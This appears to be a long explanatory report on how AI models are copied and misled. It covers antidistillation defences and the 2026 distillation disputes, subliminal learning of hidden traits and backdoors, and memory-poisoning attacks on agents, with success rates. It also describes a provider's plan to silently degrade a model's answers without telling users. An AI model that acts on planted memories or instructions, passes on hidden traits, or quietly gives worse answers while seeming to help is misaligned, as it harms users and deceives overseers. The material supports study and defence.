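In the first four cases, deception wasn't rewarded directly, but it could help the agents achieve another goal. The robots provide the clearest evidence that deception can develop from nothing, because they started with random behaviour and the researchers could compare them with robots that had no working lights or couldn't see the lights. Language models are trained on text that contains many examples of people lying, so when they deceive without a reward for it, they may be using a strategy learned from that text instead of discovering a new one.

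## Can a language model resist being copied by altering its answers?

A company that sells access to a language model is a demonstrator, even if unwillingly, because customers can collect the model's replies and train another model on them. The company can forbid this in its terms of use. It can also alter the replies so that they still help a reader but are less useful for training another model, a technique called antidistillation. Most antidistillation research concerns reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that many models write before they answer.

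### Why the working is worth copying

A student that trains on a trace learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. This is behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. A trace demonstrates hundreds of actions, compared with only a few in a bare answer, and shows how the teacher got from the question to the answer.

Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, compared training with and without traces on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the model scored 0.8 per cent before training and 3.4 per cent after training on questions and answers alone. Training on traces from three commercial models raised this to between 52 and 55 per cent. Some of that gain probably came from learning to write out any working at all, since the starting score is implausibly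 low for a model this size. On MATH, a harder set, traces helped much less, raising the score from 11 per cent with answers alone to between 12 and 16 per cent.

Many providers now hide the full reasoning and show a summary, but student models can also learn from summaries. Xu Chao reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on a test by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Student models trained on Claude's full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on a programming benchmark, and those trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. Allouah and colleagues describe work by Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, who trained a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from summaries and answers.

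### Shifting the odds against the student

Antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, alters a trace as the teacher generates it. The provider doesn't know what model a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy student.

The provider first finds a small change to the proxy's parameters that would make it worse at a set of test problems. At each step, the teacher, the original proxy and the worsened proxy each compute probabilities for the next token. If the worsened proxy assigns a token a lower probability than the original does, training on that token would tend to make the proxy better at the problems. The method lowers the teacher's probability for such tokens, raises it for tokens with the opposite effect, and samples the next token from the adjusted probabilities.

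Suppose the teacher gives "multiply" and "perhaps" a 50 per cent probability each as the next word. The original proxy gives them probabilities of 0.20 and 0.10, and the worsened version gives them 0.18 and 0.12, so the ratios of worsened to original are 0.9 and 1.2. The provider chooses how strongly to act on these ratios. If it multiplies each of the teacher's probabilities by the fifth power of the ratio and rescales the results to sum to 100 per cent, "multiply" falls to 19 per cent and "perhaps" rises to 81 per cent.

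Allouah and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with a seven-billion-parameter teacher. The proxy and the student came from different model families, as they probably would in practice. The defence cut the student's accuracy from 57 to 34 per cent and the teacher's from 87 to 82 per cent.

The defense also made some traces unreadable. When the question was how many seats would stay empty on a plane, one defended trace just repeated the question, with the word "raid" scattered through it. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) point out that a copier can easily filter out such traces or ask for new ones.

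### Rewriting the trace afterwards

A provider can instead edit the teacher's output after it is generated. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) had a second language model rewrite each trace. To find a good instruction for the rewriter, they had another model propose several, trained proxy students on the rewritten traces, and scored each instruction by how far the students' accuracy fell. They then gave these scores to the model that had proposed the instructions so it could propose new ones.

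On GSM8K, the accuracy of a Llama-3.2-3B student fell from 57.7 to 8.6 per cent, while the teacher's rose from 88.8 to 91.6 per cent because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. Students did even worse when Ma and colleagues either paraphrased the rewritten traces before training or used a method that gives more weight to the most informative steps.

However, Allouah and colleagues found that the median length of the rewritten GSM8K traces that Ma and colleagues published had fallen from 240 words to 2. Almost 72 per cent of the traces had five words or fewer. The student's 8.6 per cent is not far above the 3.4 per cent that the same model scored in Allouah and colleagues' own test after training on answers alone. The traces had almost no reasoning left to recover, which would explain why paraphrasing and reweighting didn't help. Ma and colleagues set out to preserve the meaning of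 the traces, but on GSM8K their best method mostly removes the working, which a provider could do more simply by hiding it.

Rewriting may be more useful for proving that copying took place than for preventing it. Ma and colleagues also had the rewriter insert a secret association between a trigger and a response into 10 per cent of traces. With 20 test questions, they detected the association in at least 99 per cent of trials with each of three students, and wrongly detected it in at most 2 per cent of trials with students that had not copied the teacher.

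### Removing the steps that steer the rest

Hartman and colleagues argue that a defence should limit how visible its changes are. In their formulation, the provider looks for the set of traces that leaves even the best-trained student as weak as possible while staying statistically close to the teacher's normal output.

One method deletes a few "thought anchors" from the teacher's reasoning trace. These are sentences that unusually strongly influence the rest of the trace, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". The method finds them by identifying parts of the teacher's network that repeatedly focus attention on a few earlier sentences instead of spreading it evenly, then scoring each sentence by how much of this attention it gets. It removes up to a set number of high-scoring sentences, starting with those that plan, express doubt or check earlier work, and keeps the calculations and final answer.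 Unlike antidistillation sampling, it doesn't need a proxy student.

Hartman and colleagues found that the method consistently hindered four small students on three sets of problems without affecting the teacher's answers. Their evidence for why it works is weaker. They expected students to inherit the teacher's anchors, and training on the teacher's traces did bring the two models' rankings of sentences closer together. But on MATH the correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.78, so most of the agreement existed before training.

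Removing sentences from a trace resembles the selective disclosure that Gao studied, in which a sender leaves out genuine observations but adds nothing false. The omissions are hard for the copier to notice because it doesn't know how long the original was. Readers can't notice them either, even though they may want to know where the model was uncertain.

### The distillation game

Testers usually assume that a student trains equally on every trace it receives. Allouah and colleagues call this a passive student and ask what happens if the student is more selective. They describe the contest as

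min over π_rel, max over π_eff, of the average of v(x, y)

Here x is a question, y is a trace, and v(x, y) is how much training on that trace would help the student. The undefended teacher produces traces with probabilities π_ref. The provider moves first and releases a defended version, π_rel, which must stay within a distance ε of π_ref so that the replies remain useful. The student then chooses how much weight to give each kind of trace, so it effectively trains on a different distribution, π_eff. This must stay within a distance ρ of π_rel, because the student can only reweight the traces it has, not invent new ones. Both distances are KL divergences, which measure how much one probability distribution differs from another.

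Each side's best response to the other is an exponential reweighting:

π_eff(y | x) ∝ π_rel(y | x) · e^(ηv)

π_rel(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(−λv)

The student favours valuable traces and the teacher avoids them. The strengths of these tendencies, η and λ, depend on how far each model may depart from its starting point.

Suppose a teacher can answer a question with full working (worth 2 to a student), with brief working (worth 1), or by just repeating the question before answering (worth 0). With λ = 1, the provider multiplies the probability of full working by e⁻² (0.135) and that of brief working by e⁻¹ (0.368), then rescales all three probabilities to add up to 1.

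| Trace | Value | Undefended teacher | Defended teacher, λ = 1 | Student's weights, η = 1 | Student's weights, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full working | 2 | 50% | 18% | 50% | 78% |
| Brief working | 1 | 30% | 29% | 30% | 17% |
| Repeated question | 0 | 20% | 53% | 20% | 4% |
| Average value | | 1.30 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 1.74 |

The defence halves the average value of a trace to a passive student. A student that reweights with η = 1 recovers the original mixture exactly, and one with η = 2 does better than a passive student of the undefended teacher. But reweighting can't restore variety. Out of 1,000 released traces, about 180 would show full working, down from 500, so the student has to learn more from each.

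A provider that expected the student to do this would face a harder problem. Allouah and colleagues prove that this problem has a solution, but the defences they test use the simpler rule above.

### What a selective student recovers

In the experiments, the student processed traces in batches of six. For each batch, it calculated which change to its parameters would most reduce its errors on a separate set of problems, then gave more weight to traces that would push its parameters in that direction. Antidistillation sampling uses the same measure of a trace's usefulness, but to hinder the student rather than help it.

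Allouah and colleagues also propose a cheaper defence, called Product-of-Experts. It treats a trace as valuable if the teacher finds it much more likely than a proxy student does. Putting this measure into the teacher's best response gives a blend of the two models:

π_rel ∝ π_ref^(1−λ) · π_proxy^λ

If the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.8 and the proxy gives it 0.2, with the remaining probability on a second token, a blend with λ = 0.65 gives the first token about 0.4. The provider only has to run the proxy alongside the teacher and doesn't need to estimate how training would change it. The results on GSM8K were as follows:

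| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Passive student | Selective student | Time to generate traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64× |

Against antidistillation sampling, the selective student was about 50 per cent more accurate than the passive one. The relative gain was the same on MATH, where accuracy rose from 9 to 13 per cent. Against the defence that needs less computation, the gain was 26 per cent on GSM8K and 44 per cent on MATH.

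In these results, both defences seem to give little protection for the accuracy the teacher loses. On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling reduces the teacher's accuracy by about 5 percentage points and the selective student's by about the same amount. Product-of-Experts reduces the teacher's by nearly 6 points and the student's by 7. Product-of-Experts does leave more readable traces, as rated by a language model on whether a person could check each step. The model's ratings agreed fairly well with a human's on a sample of 30.

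Discarding obvious nonsense accounts for only part of the selective student's success. When Allouah and colleagues removed traces with unexpected scripts or long runs of a repeated token, passive students improved by only 3 to 5 percentage points. Selective students that used the unfiltered traces still beat them by 13 to 16 points.

Antidistillation sampling is also sensitive to the choice of proxy. With a proxy half the size and the same settings, the teacher's accuracy fell to 21 per cent. Weakening the defence restored the teacher's accuracy to 82 per cent, but the selective student then scored 52 per cent, as before.

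These figures probably understate what a real copier could recover, because it could do more than reweight, for example by asking further questions or combining several teachers. The experiments also use small models and short maths problems, so they don't show how well either defence would protect a large model doing long programming tasks, which copiers seem to want most.

### The disputes of 2026

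In February 2026, American developers accused Chinese companies of copying their models on a large scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions, and that Google documented similar attempts on its own model. The White House made the same charge in April. According to PC Gamer, the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

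In September, the US National Security Agency, the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026). It accuses six companies, the three Anthropic had named plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and describes copying as the core of their development strategy.

The advisory's dates can't all be right. According to the advisory, DeepSeek copied several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. One of them is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1. Later versions of V3 could have used it, but only after the period the advisory gives.

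US security agencies advise AI developers to detect suspicious accounts, share information with one another, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers so that copying is less useful. According to *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers…* (Hsiao, 2026), developers would alter responses to requests they are highly confident are malicious, without telling the user.

The same advisory says that copiers run "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures" and switch automatically between routes when a provider blocks one. A copier with thousands of accounts could send the same question from several of them and compare the replies, so crude changes to the answers would probably fail. The results of Allouah and colleagues suggest that a copier could recover much of what it lost to subtler changes without identifying them.

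### Withholding and misleading

A provider that withholds its reasoning gives a copier less to learn from, while one that misleads the copier gives it answers that are worse than they appear. Silently altering replies fits the earlier definition of manipulation, because it steers the learner for the demonstrator's benefit and leaves the learner worse off than honest demonstration would. Whether it is wrong to do this to a copier that has broken the terms of use is a separate question.

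Most of the measures Anthropic describes withhold information from copiers. Its software sends Claude's reasoning to developers in encrypted blocks, which they return with each new message so that the model can continue its work. Copiers found that they could get Claude to decrypt and print the reasoning by editing the part of the conversation that preceded a block. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the system now checks that a block comes back with the same conversation that produced it. If it doesn't, the developer gets an error or can choose to continue without the block. On several newer models, only the account that created a block, or one linked to it, can use it.

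OpenAI also encrypts its models' reasoning and keeps it out of their final answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated the model into reproducing its reasoning, without breaking the encryption. The company says it disrupted the campaign, which had begun by early July 2026. Withholding reasoning may also strengthen a provider's legal position. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that trade secret law protects only what a company makes reasonable efforts to keep secret, and anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary replies.

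In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic estimates that its new methods have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. The figure refers to reasoning tokens, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). It doesn't measure how good the resulting students are. In Anthropic's test, students learned a great deal from summaries, so copiers could still get most of the benefit after losing most of the reasoning.

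It is less clear how far companies mislead copiers. The National CIO Review's *Claude AI Model Extraction* reports that Anthropic has added countermeasures to its products and models to make their outputs less useful for illicit training. That description could cover either approach.

The clearest case of silent alteration was aimed at language-model development rather than copying. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it passed suspected distillation requests to a weaker model and told the user. But for requests about developing advanced language models, it planned to make Fable less effective without telling the user, by changing the prompt, the model's internal activity or some of its parameters. It expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a forum post, records that Anthropic made these safeguards visible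 too after strong objections from AI researchers.

The post also gives the best argument for altering answers without saying so. An attacker who sees a refusal knows that the attempt has failed and can keep adjusting its requests until one gets through. It learns much less from a slightly worse answer. One commenter replied that a well-funded copier would soon learn to recognise the altered answers. Another doubted this, because a copier that had never seen the model at its best would have nothing to compare those answers with.

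### When the suspect is innocent

Any filter that looks for copiers will sometimes flag other customers. Xu reports that Anthropic's filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. Even with a rate that low, many flagged requests can be legitimate if copiers send only a small share of all requests. Suppose copiers send 1,000 out of every million requests and the filter catches 900 of those. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it also flags 999 legitimate requests, so more than half of the requests it flags are legitimate. If copiers send 10,000 out of every million and the filter catches the same proportion, about one flagged request in ten is legitimate.

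If a provider blocks these requests openly, customers lose time and sometimes money. Since late September, Anthropic has charged for requests that its filters block if the filter's false alarm rate is below 0.1 per cent. The checks on encrypted reasoning also affect developers who edit earlier messages for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long conversation or changing the tools the model can use. These developers have to either adapt their software or let the model continue without its earlier reasoning, which can make it generate much more text.

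But these customers at least know that something has happened. A customer who wasn't told that a teacher was defended by antidistillation sampling would get about five more wrong answers per hundred on problems like those in GSM8K, and would have no reason to suspect the provider. The forum post argues that not telling customers also removes the pressure to improve the filter, because people can't report mistakes they can't see. One commenter had asked Fable to check the mathematics in a machine learning paper, and got a notice that a weaker model had taken over. The weaker model's work was good enough that the commenter wouldn't have noticed the switch without being told.

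A provider's financial incentives don't protect customers it mistakes for copiers. Xu reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by turning away copiers' requests, which amounted to trillions of tokens. A provider that altered its replies instead could keep charging both groups.

Silent alteration could also harm people who use the copy, who may not know where its training data came from. Student models can pick up traits that nobody meant to teach them, so a provider that spoils its model's reasoning to protect its business can't be sure that worse maths will be the only effect on the student.

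## Can bad lessons travel in examples that look harmless?

A student model can pick up a teacher's traits from data that has nothing to do with those traits. Cloud, Le and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning in 2025 and published a journal version in *Nature* in April 2026. Someone reading the training data would find nothing wrong with it. Agents that learn by consulting records of past work have a similar weakness, because a planted record can look just like a useful one.

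### Preferences hidden in lists of numbers

In the standard experiment, researchers give a "teacher" language model a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation, telling it to love a certain animal. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers and discard any reply that contains anything but numbers. They then train a "student", a fresh copy of the original model without the system prompt, on the remaining lists and ask it about its favourite animal.

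In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 10,000 lists each. Before training, the model named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of its answers. After training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher, it did so in up to 50.4 per cent with its usual system prompt.

Student models can pick up harmful traits as well as harmless ones, such as a fondness for wolves. Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない*, a Japanese summary of the journal article, reports that students produced harmful outputs after training on numbers from a misaligned teacher, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites later work in which capabilities and backdoors passed to students in the same way.

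The effect appears mainly when teacher and student are the same model, such as GPT-4.1. According to Nature Asia, the researchers also caution that preferences for particular animals and trees are simple traits, so it isn't clear how more complex ones would transfer.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes one small training step towards some goal. If the student then takes a small step towards matching the teacher's outputs on any subject, that step will not move the student away from the teacher's goal and will usually move it closer.

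A model with two weights, x and y, shows how this works. Say its liking for owls equals x, and the numbers it writes depend on 0.6x + 0.8y. Training the teacher to like owls raises x by 0.1, which shifts that sum by 0.06. The student trains only on the teacher's numbers, and gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on them. To match the shift, the student raises x by 0.036 and y by 0.048. It now likes owls more, although nothing in its training data was about owls.

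The student would also like owls more if the numbers depended on −0.6x + 0.8y. The teacher's numbers would then shift by −0.06, and the student would again raise x by 0.036 to match them. The sign of x's coefficient makes no difference because the coefficient is applied twice, first when the teacher's change shifts its numbers and again when the student learns from them. But if the teacher used the first formula and the student used the second, the student would lower x and like owls less.

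As *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out, the theorem guarantees only the student's first step, and real training takes many. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training on a small network with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three extra outputs that meant nothing. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started with the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. Over 100 runs, the student then recognised 55 per cent of real digits on average, compared with about 10 per cent by chance.

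On 78 per cent of training steps, the student's update pointed very slightly in the direction that would improve its digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10 per cent, and the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. But this remedy works only if the developer knows which trait to block. A more general remedy keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training and then gradually relaxes that constraint, but it lowered accuracy only to 49 per cent.

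*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses similar mathematics to explain why random noise transmits more than real images in this experiment. Noise exercises all parts of the network, while real images exercise only some. Data with no apparent meaning is therefore not necessarily safer.

### Two explanations for language models

Researchers disagree about what a language model learns from the numbers. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that it is mostly a single direction in the model's activations, the internal values it computes as it reads. They compared a model's average activations with and without an instruction to love cats. Adding the difference to an ordinary model's activations, a technique called steering, makes that model act as if it had received the instruction.

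When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from a teacher while it wrote its numbers, students learned almost no preference for cats. Students of an unaltered teacher developed a closely matching direction, and undoing that change removed more than half of their new preference. The theory also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, those for which steering worked well tended to be the ones students learned to prefer. Steering had no effect for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn to prefer them.

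This account also explains why the effect rarely passes between different models. Another model represents cats with a different direction, which would not help it predict the teacher's numbers.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found a single direction only when they had created the teacher by steering it. When they gave teachers a written instruction to love an animal instead, the students acquired the preference but showed little sign of the expected direction. This may be because Hadley and Gultepe had derived that direction from questions about each animal, not from the instruction. However, they also tried to learn a single direction from the numbers that the instructed teachers generated, and this failed. They used different models from those in Blank and colleagues' main experiments, so both results could be right.

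In another test, researchers added random noise to a model's weights before using the model as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another. This suggests that the signal depends at least partly on accidental links between animals and numbers, rather than meaningful ones that a person could learn to spot.

Nief and colleagues instead focus on how the student trains. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), an economical way to fine-tune a model. It leaves each large table of weights W₀ unchanged and learns a small correction:

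W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. The rank r is the width of B and the height of A, and α sets the size of the correction. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers, but a correction of rank 8 contains only 64,000. Nief and colleagues suggest that a student restricted in this way may find it easier to imitate the numbers by adopting the teacher's preference than by learning the number patterns themselves. Their results for the wolf were as follows:

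| Rank of the correction | Answers that name the wolf |
|---|---|
| Before training | 8.9% |
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 8 | 20.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% |
| 128 | 37.1% |
| 512 | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. The student trained with a system prompt that called it Qwen named the wolf 50.4 per cent of the time, compared with 12.9 per cent without that prompt. Switching off the correction only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect for the animals tested this way.

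The two explanations are largely compatible, since one describes what the student learns and the other describes the conditions under which it learns. Blank and colleagues also found that preferences transferred only under low-rank training, and Nief and colleagues found that the main direction of the correction accounted for most of the effect at ranks below 64.

Still, "artefact" may be too strong a word, because Kitkana and Arora's digit network shows the effect without LoRA. Cloud and colleagues also got consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public. But small changes in set-up matter a lot. With Llama 3.1, Hadley and Gultepe found that students of instructed teachers named the target animal almost every time, whereas Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning with the same model.

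### Traits that miss their target

A student may also acquire a trait that the teacher did not have. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals or cities, then measured how much training raised the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers. If the teacher loved emerald, for example, the student's preference for green could rise more than its preference for emerald.

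The teacher's own answer gained the most in 24.7 per cent of 900 cases, about seven times as often as expected by chance with 30 possible answers. In the remaining cases, another answer gained more. These other gains were concentrated among related answers, such as similar colours, so a developer who tested a student only for the teacher's exact preference could miss changes in related preferences.

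### Could a demonstrator use this on purpose?

A strategic demonstrator would first need a copy of the model that the learner starts from. This is easy if the learner's developer is fine-tuning a popular open model, and hard if the developer has trained its own. Antidistillation is aimed at companies that distill a rival's model. These companies usually start from a different model than the rival's, so they are probably less exposed to this effect.

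The demonstrator could then rehearse the attack. It could use steering to find which traits are likely to transfer, create several datasets, train its own copy on each, and publish the dataset that worked best. Choosing among datasets could help considerably, because Nief and colleagues found that results varied much more between datasets than between training runs on the same dataset.

Whether a trait passes to the student would still depend on the developer's choices. The LoRA rank has to suit the trait, and the student's system prompt has to be similar in training and in use. Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent did not transmit preferences, while Adam, a popular method that scales each weight's updates separately, did. But a demonstrator may not need to know these settings if the developer uses common defaults, and Nief and colleagues note that LoRA is widespread in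 commercial fine-tuning services.

The developer could also destroy the signal without knowing it was there. Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data removes the effect. However, Blank and colleagues found that paraphrases written by a biased teacher can themselves carry a trait.

Inspecting the data before training is less promising. Hadley and Gultepe ran the original model on the teachers' numbers and found no trace of the favourite animal in its activations. Its gradients, the changes that training would make, pointed weakly towards the right animal if the teacher had been steered, but showed nothing useful if the teacher had received an instruction. Even the weak signal helped only someone who already had a list of possible traits.

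The attack therefore seems feasible against a developer who fine-tunes a well-known open model with standard settings on data from a stranger. It is less clear how much of the data the stranger would have to supply. In the animal experiments, students trained only on the biased teacher's output, so the results don't show how much honest data would dilute the effect.

### Records of past successes

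Agents that reuse stored records instead of retraining can pick up bad lessons too. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) describes an agent that keeps records of its own successes. For each new task, it searches these records for similar tasks, by shared words, closeness in meaning, or both. It adds the best matches to its prompt as examples, including the steps taken, and then works on the task. If it judges the result a success, it stores a record of that task too.

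The agent does not check where a record came from or whether its method was sound. It retrieves records that resemble the current task and assumes they worked because they are in its memory. A planted record that describes a common task and is marked as successful meets both conditions, so the agent imitates it much as a behaviour clone imitates an expert's trajectory.

Srivastava and He tested a data analysis agent that ran on GPT-4o. They got it to build a memory from a file that looked like ordinary documentation. Ten of the 110 records in that memory recommended unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping checks on the data. Over 12 ordinary requests, the agent retrieved records 48 times, counting repeats, and 23 of those retrievals (47.9 per cent) were of unsafe records. Random selection would have produced only four or five.

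The bad records were retrieved so often because Srivastava and He had worded them to resemble common requests. They also wrote the 12 test requests, so the proportion could be quite different in normal use. They counted only the records that the agent retrieved, so the figure measures its exposure to bad advice, not how often it followed that advice.

### False memories about the user

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents did after storing false memories, though these were false facts about a user instead of records of past tasks. In the paper's scenario, an assistant reads a document from an outsider and stores a false memory, such as a preference the user never expressed. When the user starts a new conversation, the document is gone but the memory remains.

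For the attack to succeed, the assistant has to store the memory, retrieve it later and act on it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested these steps separately. The table below shows their results for memories meant to change an agent's actions. The last two columns cover only cases in which the agent had the false memory in its context.

| Model | Stored the memory | Acted on it in a closely related task | Acted on it in an unrelated task |
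|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 83% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 79% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 60% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 89% | 17% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81% | 82% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 89% | 80% | 11% |

False memories changed the agents' actions in 60 to 89 per cent of closely related tasks and 6 to 17 per cent of unrelated ones. A memory manager, a separate model that chose which memories to show, retrieved the false memory in 94 to 98 per cent of related tasks and 13 to 18 per cent of unrelated ones. Pulipaka and colleagues suggest that a false memory related to the task works because it looks like useful background, so the agent can follow it while still seeming to do what the user asked.

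Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much better protected than the other models at the first step, rarely storing a false memory of this kind. It had no such advantage at the last step, where it acted on a false memory already in place in most related tasks. Across all three steps, the attack succeeded in 3 to 66 per cent of related agent tasks, depending on the model.

### How one planted instruction spreads

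Each of these tests covers one later task at a time. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed agents through long series of tasks, such as handling email, banking and travel bookings. They added a harmful instruction once, to information that a tool returned to the agent in an early task. They compared five memory systems, which differ in how they summarise and search what an agent has seen. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Luna when each series covered one kind of work and the researchers had refined the instruction to suit the memory system.

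| Memory system | Later tasks in which the agent retrieved the instruction | Later tasks in which it carried out the attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 93% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 31% | 9% |
| Letta | 72% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 72% | 21% |
| Memora | 93% | 30% |

Graphiti kept the instruction in every run but retrieved it less than a third of the time. In one case Yang and colleagues examined, it had stored the full text, but its search returned only short facts that omitted the instruction. An agent's vulnerability therefore depends on how its memory works as well as which model runs it.

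The instruction also spread within the memory, because when an agent followed it, the record of that task could contain the instruction too. With A-MEM, 63 per cent of the retrievals that contained the instruction included at least one of these later records. Yang and colleagues suggest that a harmful instruction can look like an established rule when several records agree. The same feedback helps an agent build on its real successes.

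Attacks were less effective when the agent switched between different kinds of work, and even less so when its memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. With those conversations in memory, agents using Letta never carried out the attacker's goal, and agents using Memora did so in 5 per cent of later tasks. But many runs were long, so 45 per cent of the Memora runs still included at least one such task.

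### Defences for memory

Pulipaka and colleagues tested several ways to stop assistants from storing false memories. The simplest was telling assistants to ignore requests in documents to form memories. For memories about preferences and behaviour, this cut Gemini's storage rate from 89 per cent to zero but left GPT-5.4's at 97 per cent.

A version of the instruction improved by automated search brought the rate down to about 6 per cent or less for every model. However, when the attacker could adapt to this defence, the rate for Kimi rose from 6 to 65 per cent. Marking outside text as untrusted, with a strict reminder not to store memories from it, kept Kimi at about 3 per cent even against an adaptive attacker. The same measure left GPT-5.4 at 84 per cent. Claude and Gemini stored almost nothing under either defence.

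The instructions did not stop the assistants from saving memories when users asked them to. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried scanning documents before the assistants read them, and the best scanner was good at locating the planted text. All these measures act before a memory is stored, so they would do nothing about false memories already stored. Yang and colleagues leave testing defences to future work.

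Srivastava and He propose two further defences but did not test them. One would score retrieved records for risk and discard those that break safety rules. The other would have the agent add a digital signature to each record after completing a task successfully, and ignore any record without one. An outsider couldn't forge the signature, but if the agent followed a bad record and judged the result a success, it would sign the new record itself.

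Signatures would also offer little protection when several agents share a memory and each signs its own records. A demonstrator could still mislead the others with accurate records. For example, the traveller in the two-route example could share only its trips on the long route.

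## Can a learner detect that it is being misled?

A signature can't show that a record gives good advice, so a learner has to examine the demonstrations themselves, usually by looking for ones that don't fit with the rest. This works against some attackers, but a demonstrator that shows only real successes is much harder to catch, because the learner has to reason about runs it never saw.

### Looking for demonstrations that disagree

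Hussein, Petrik and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning*, give a behaviour clone a way to ignore some of its data. It learns a policy π and, at the same time, a weight w between 0 and 1 for each demonstration. The weights must add up to M, the number of demonstrations the learner is willing to trust. The method solves

min over w, max over π, of Σ w_d · p(s, d) · H(π(· | s))

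The sum runs over every demonstration d and state s, where p(s, d) is how often d visits s and the entropy H measures how unpredictable the policy's action is in s. The policy must match the weighted demonstrations' average values on a set of chosen features. The method picks the most random policy that does this, which adds no assumptions beyond the data. It then searches for the weights that make this policy as predictable as possible. A demonstration that contradicts the others makes the policy less predictable, so the method gives it less weight.

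Suppose three demonstrations turn left at a fork, one turns right, and M is 3. With equal weights, the policy turns right a quarter of the time and has an entropy of 0.81 bits. If the method gives full weight to the three left turns and none to the right turn, the entropy falls to zero. But if those three were hostile, the method would discard the only honest demonstration. It can also fail with three honest demonstrations and two hostile ones if M is 2, because two demonstrations from either side would bring the entropy to zero. When the hostile demonstrations agree with one another, M has to be larger than their number but no larger than the number of honest ones, which is possible only if the honest ones are in the majority.

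Hussein and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid. With two correct demonstrations and one hostile one, it gave the hostile one no weight and learned a policy that was 83 per cent accurate. With two correct demonstrations and three random ones, it discarded the random ones and reached 92 per cent. Random demonstrations are easy to spot even when they are in the majority, because they don't agree with one another. Two correct demonstrations alone gave 100 per cent accuracy, probably because they showed different routes, while each of the other tests used the same correct route twice.

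They also used two standard control tasks, driving a weak car up a hill and swinging up a jointed pendulum. They made hostile demonstrations by altering the expert's actions, for instance by swapping the car's two actions throughout. The method kept its performance when they added a few of these, while ordinary behaviour cloning and two IRL-style methods got worse. Once the hostile demonstrations outnumbered the correct ones, every method did about as badly as a random policy.

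Agreement is also a poor test for some attacks that involve only a small share of the data. The red patch in the Car Racing attack makes the driver's action easier to predict, so a method that penalises unpredictability would probably fail to detect the attack. Such a method also would not help against hidden traits in lists of random numbers.

### Keeping the good parts of a bad demonstration

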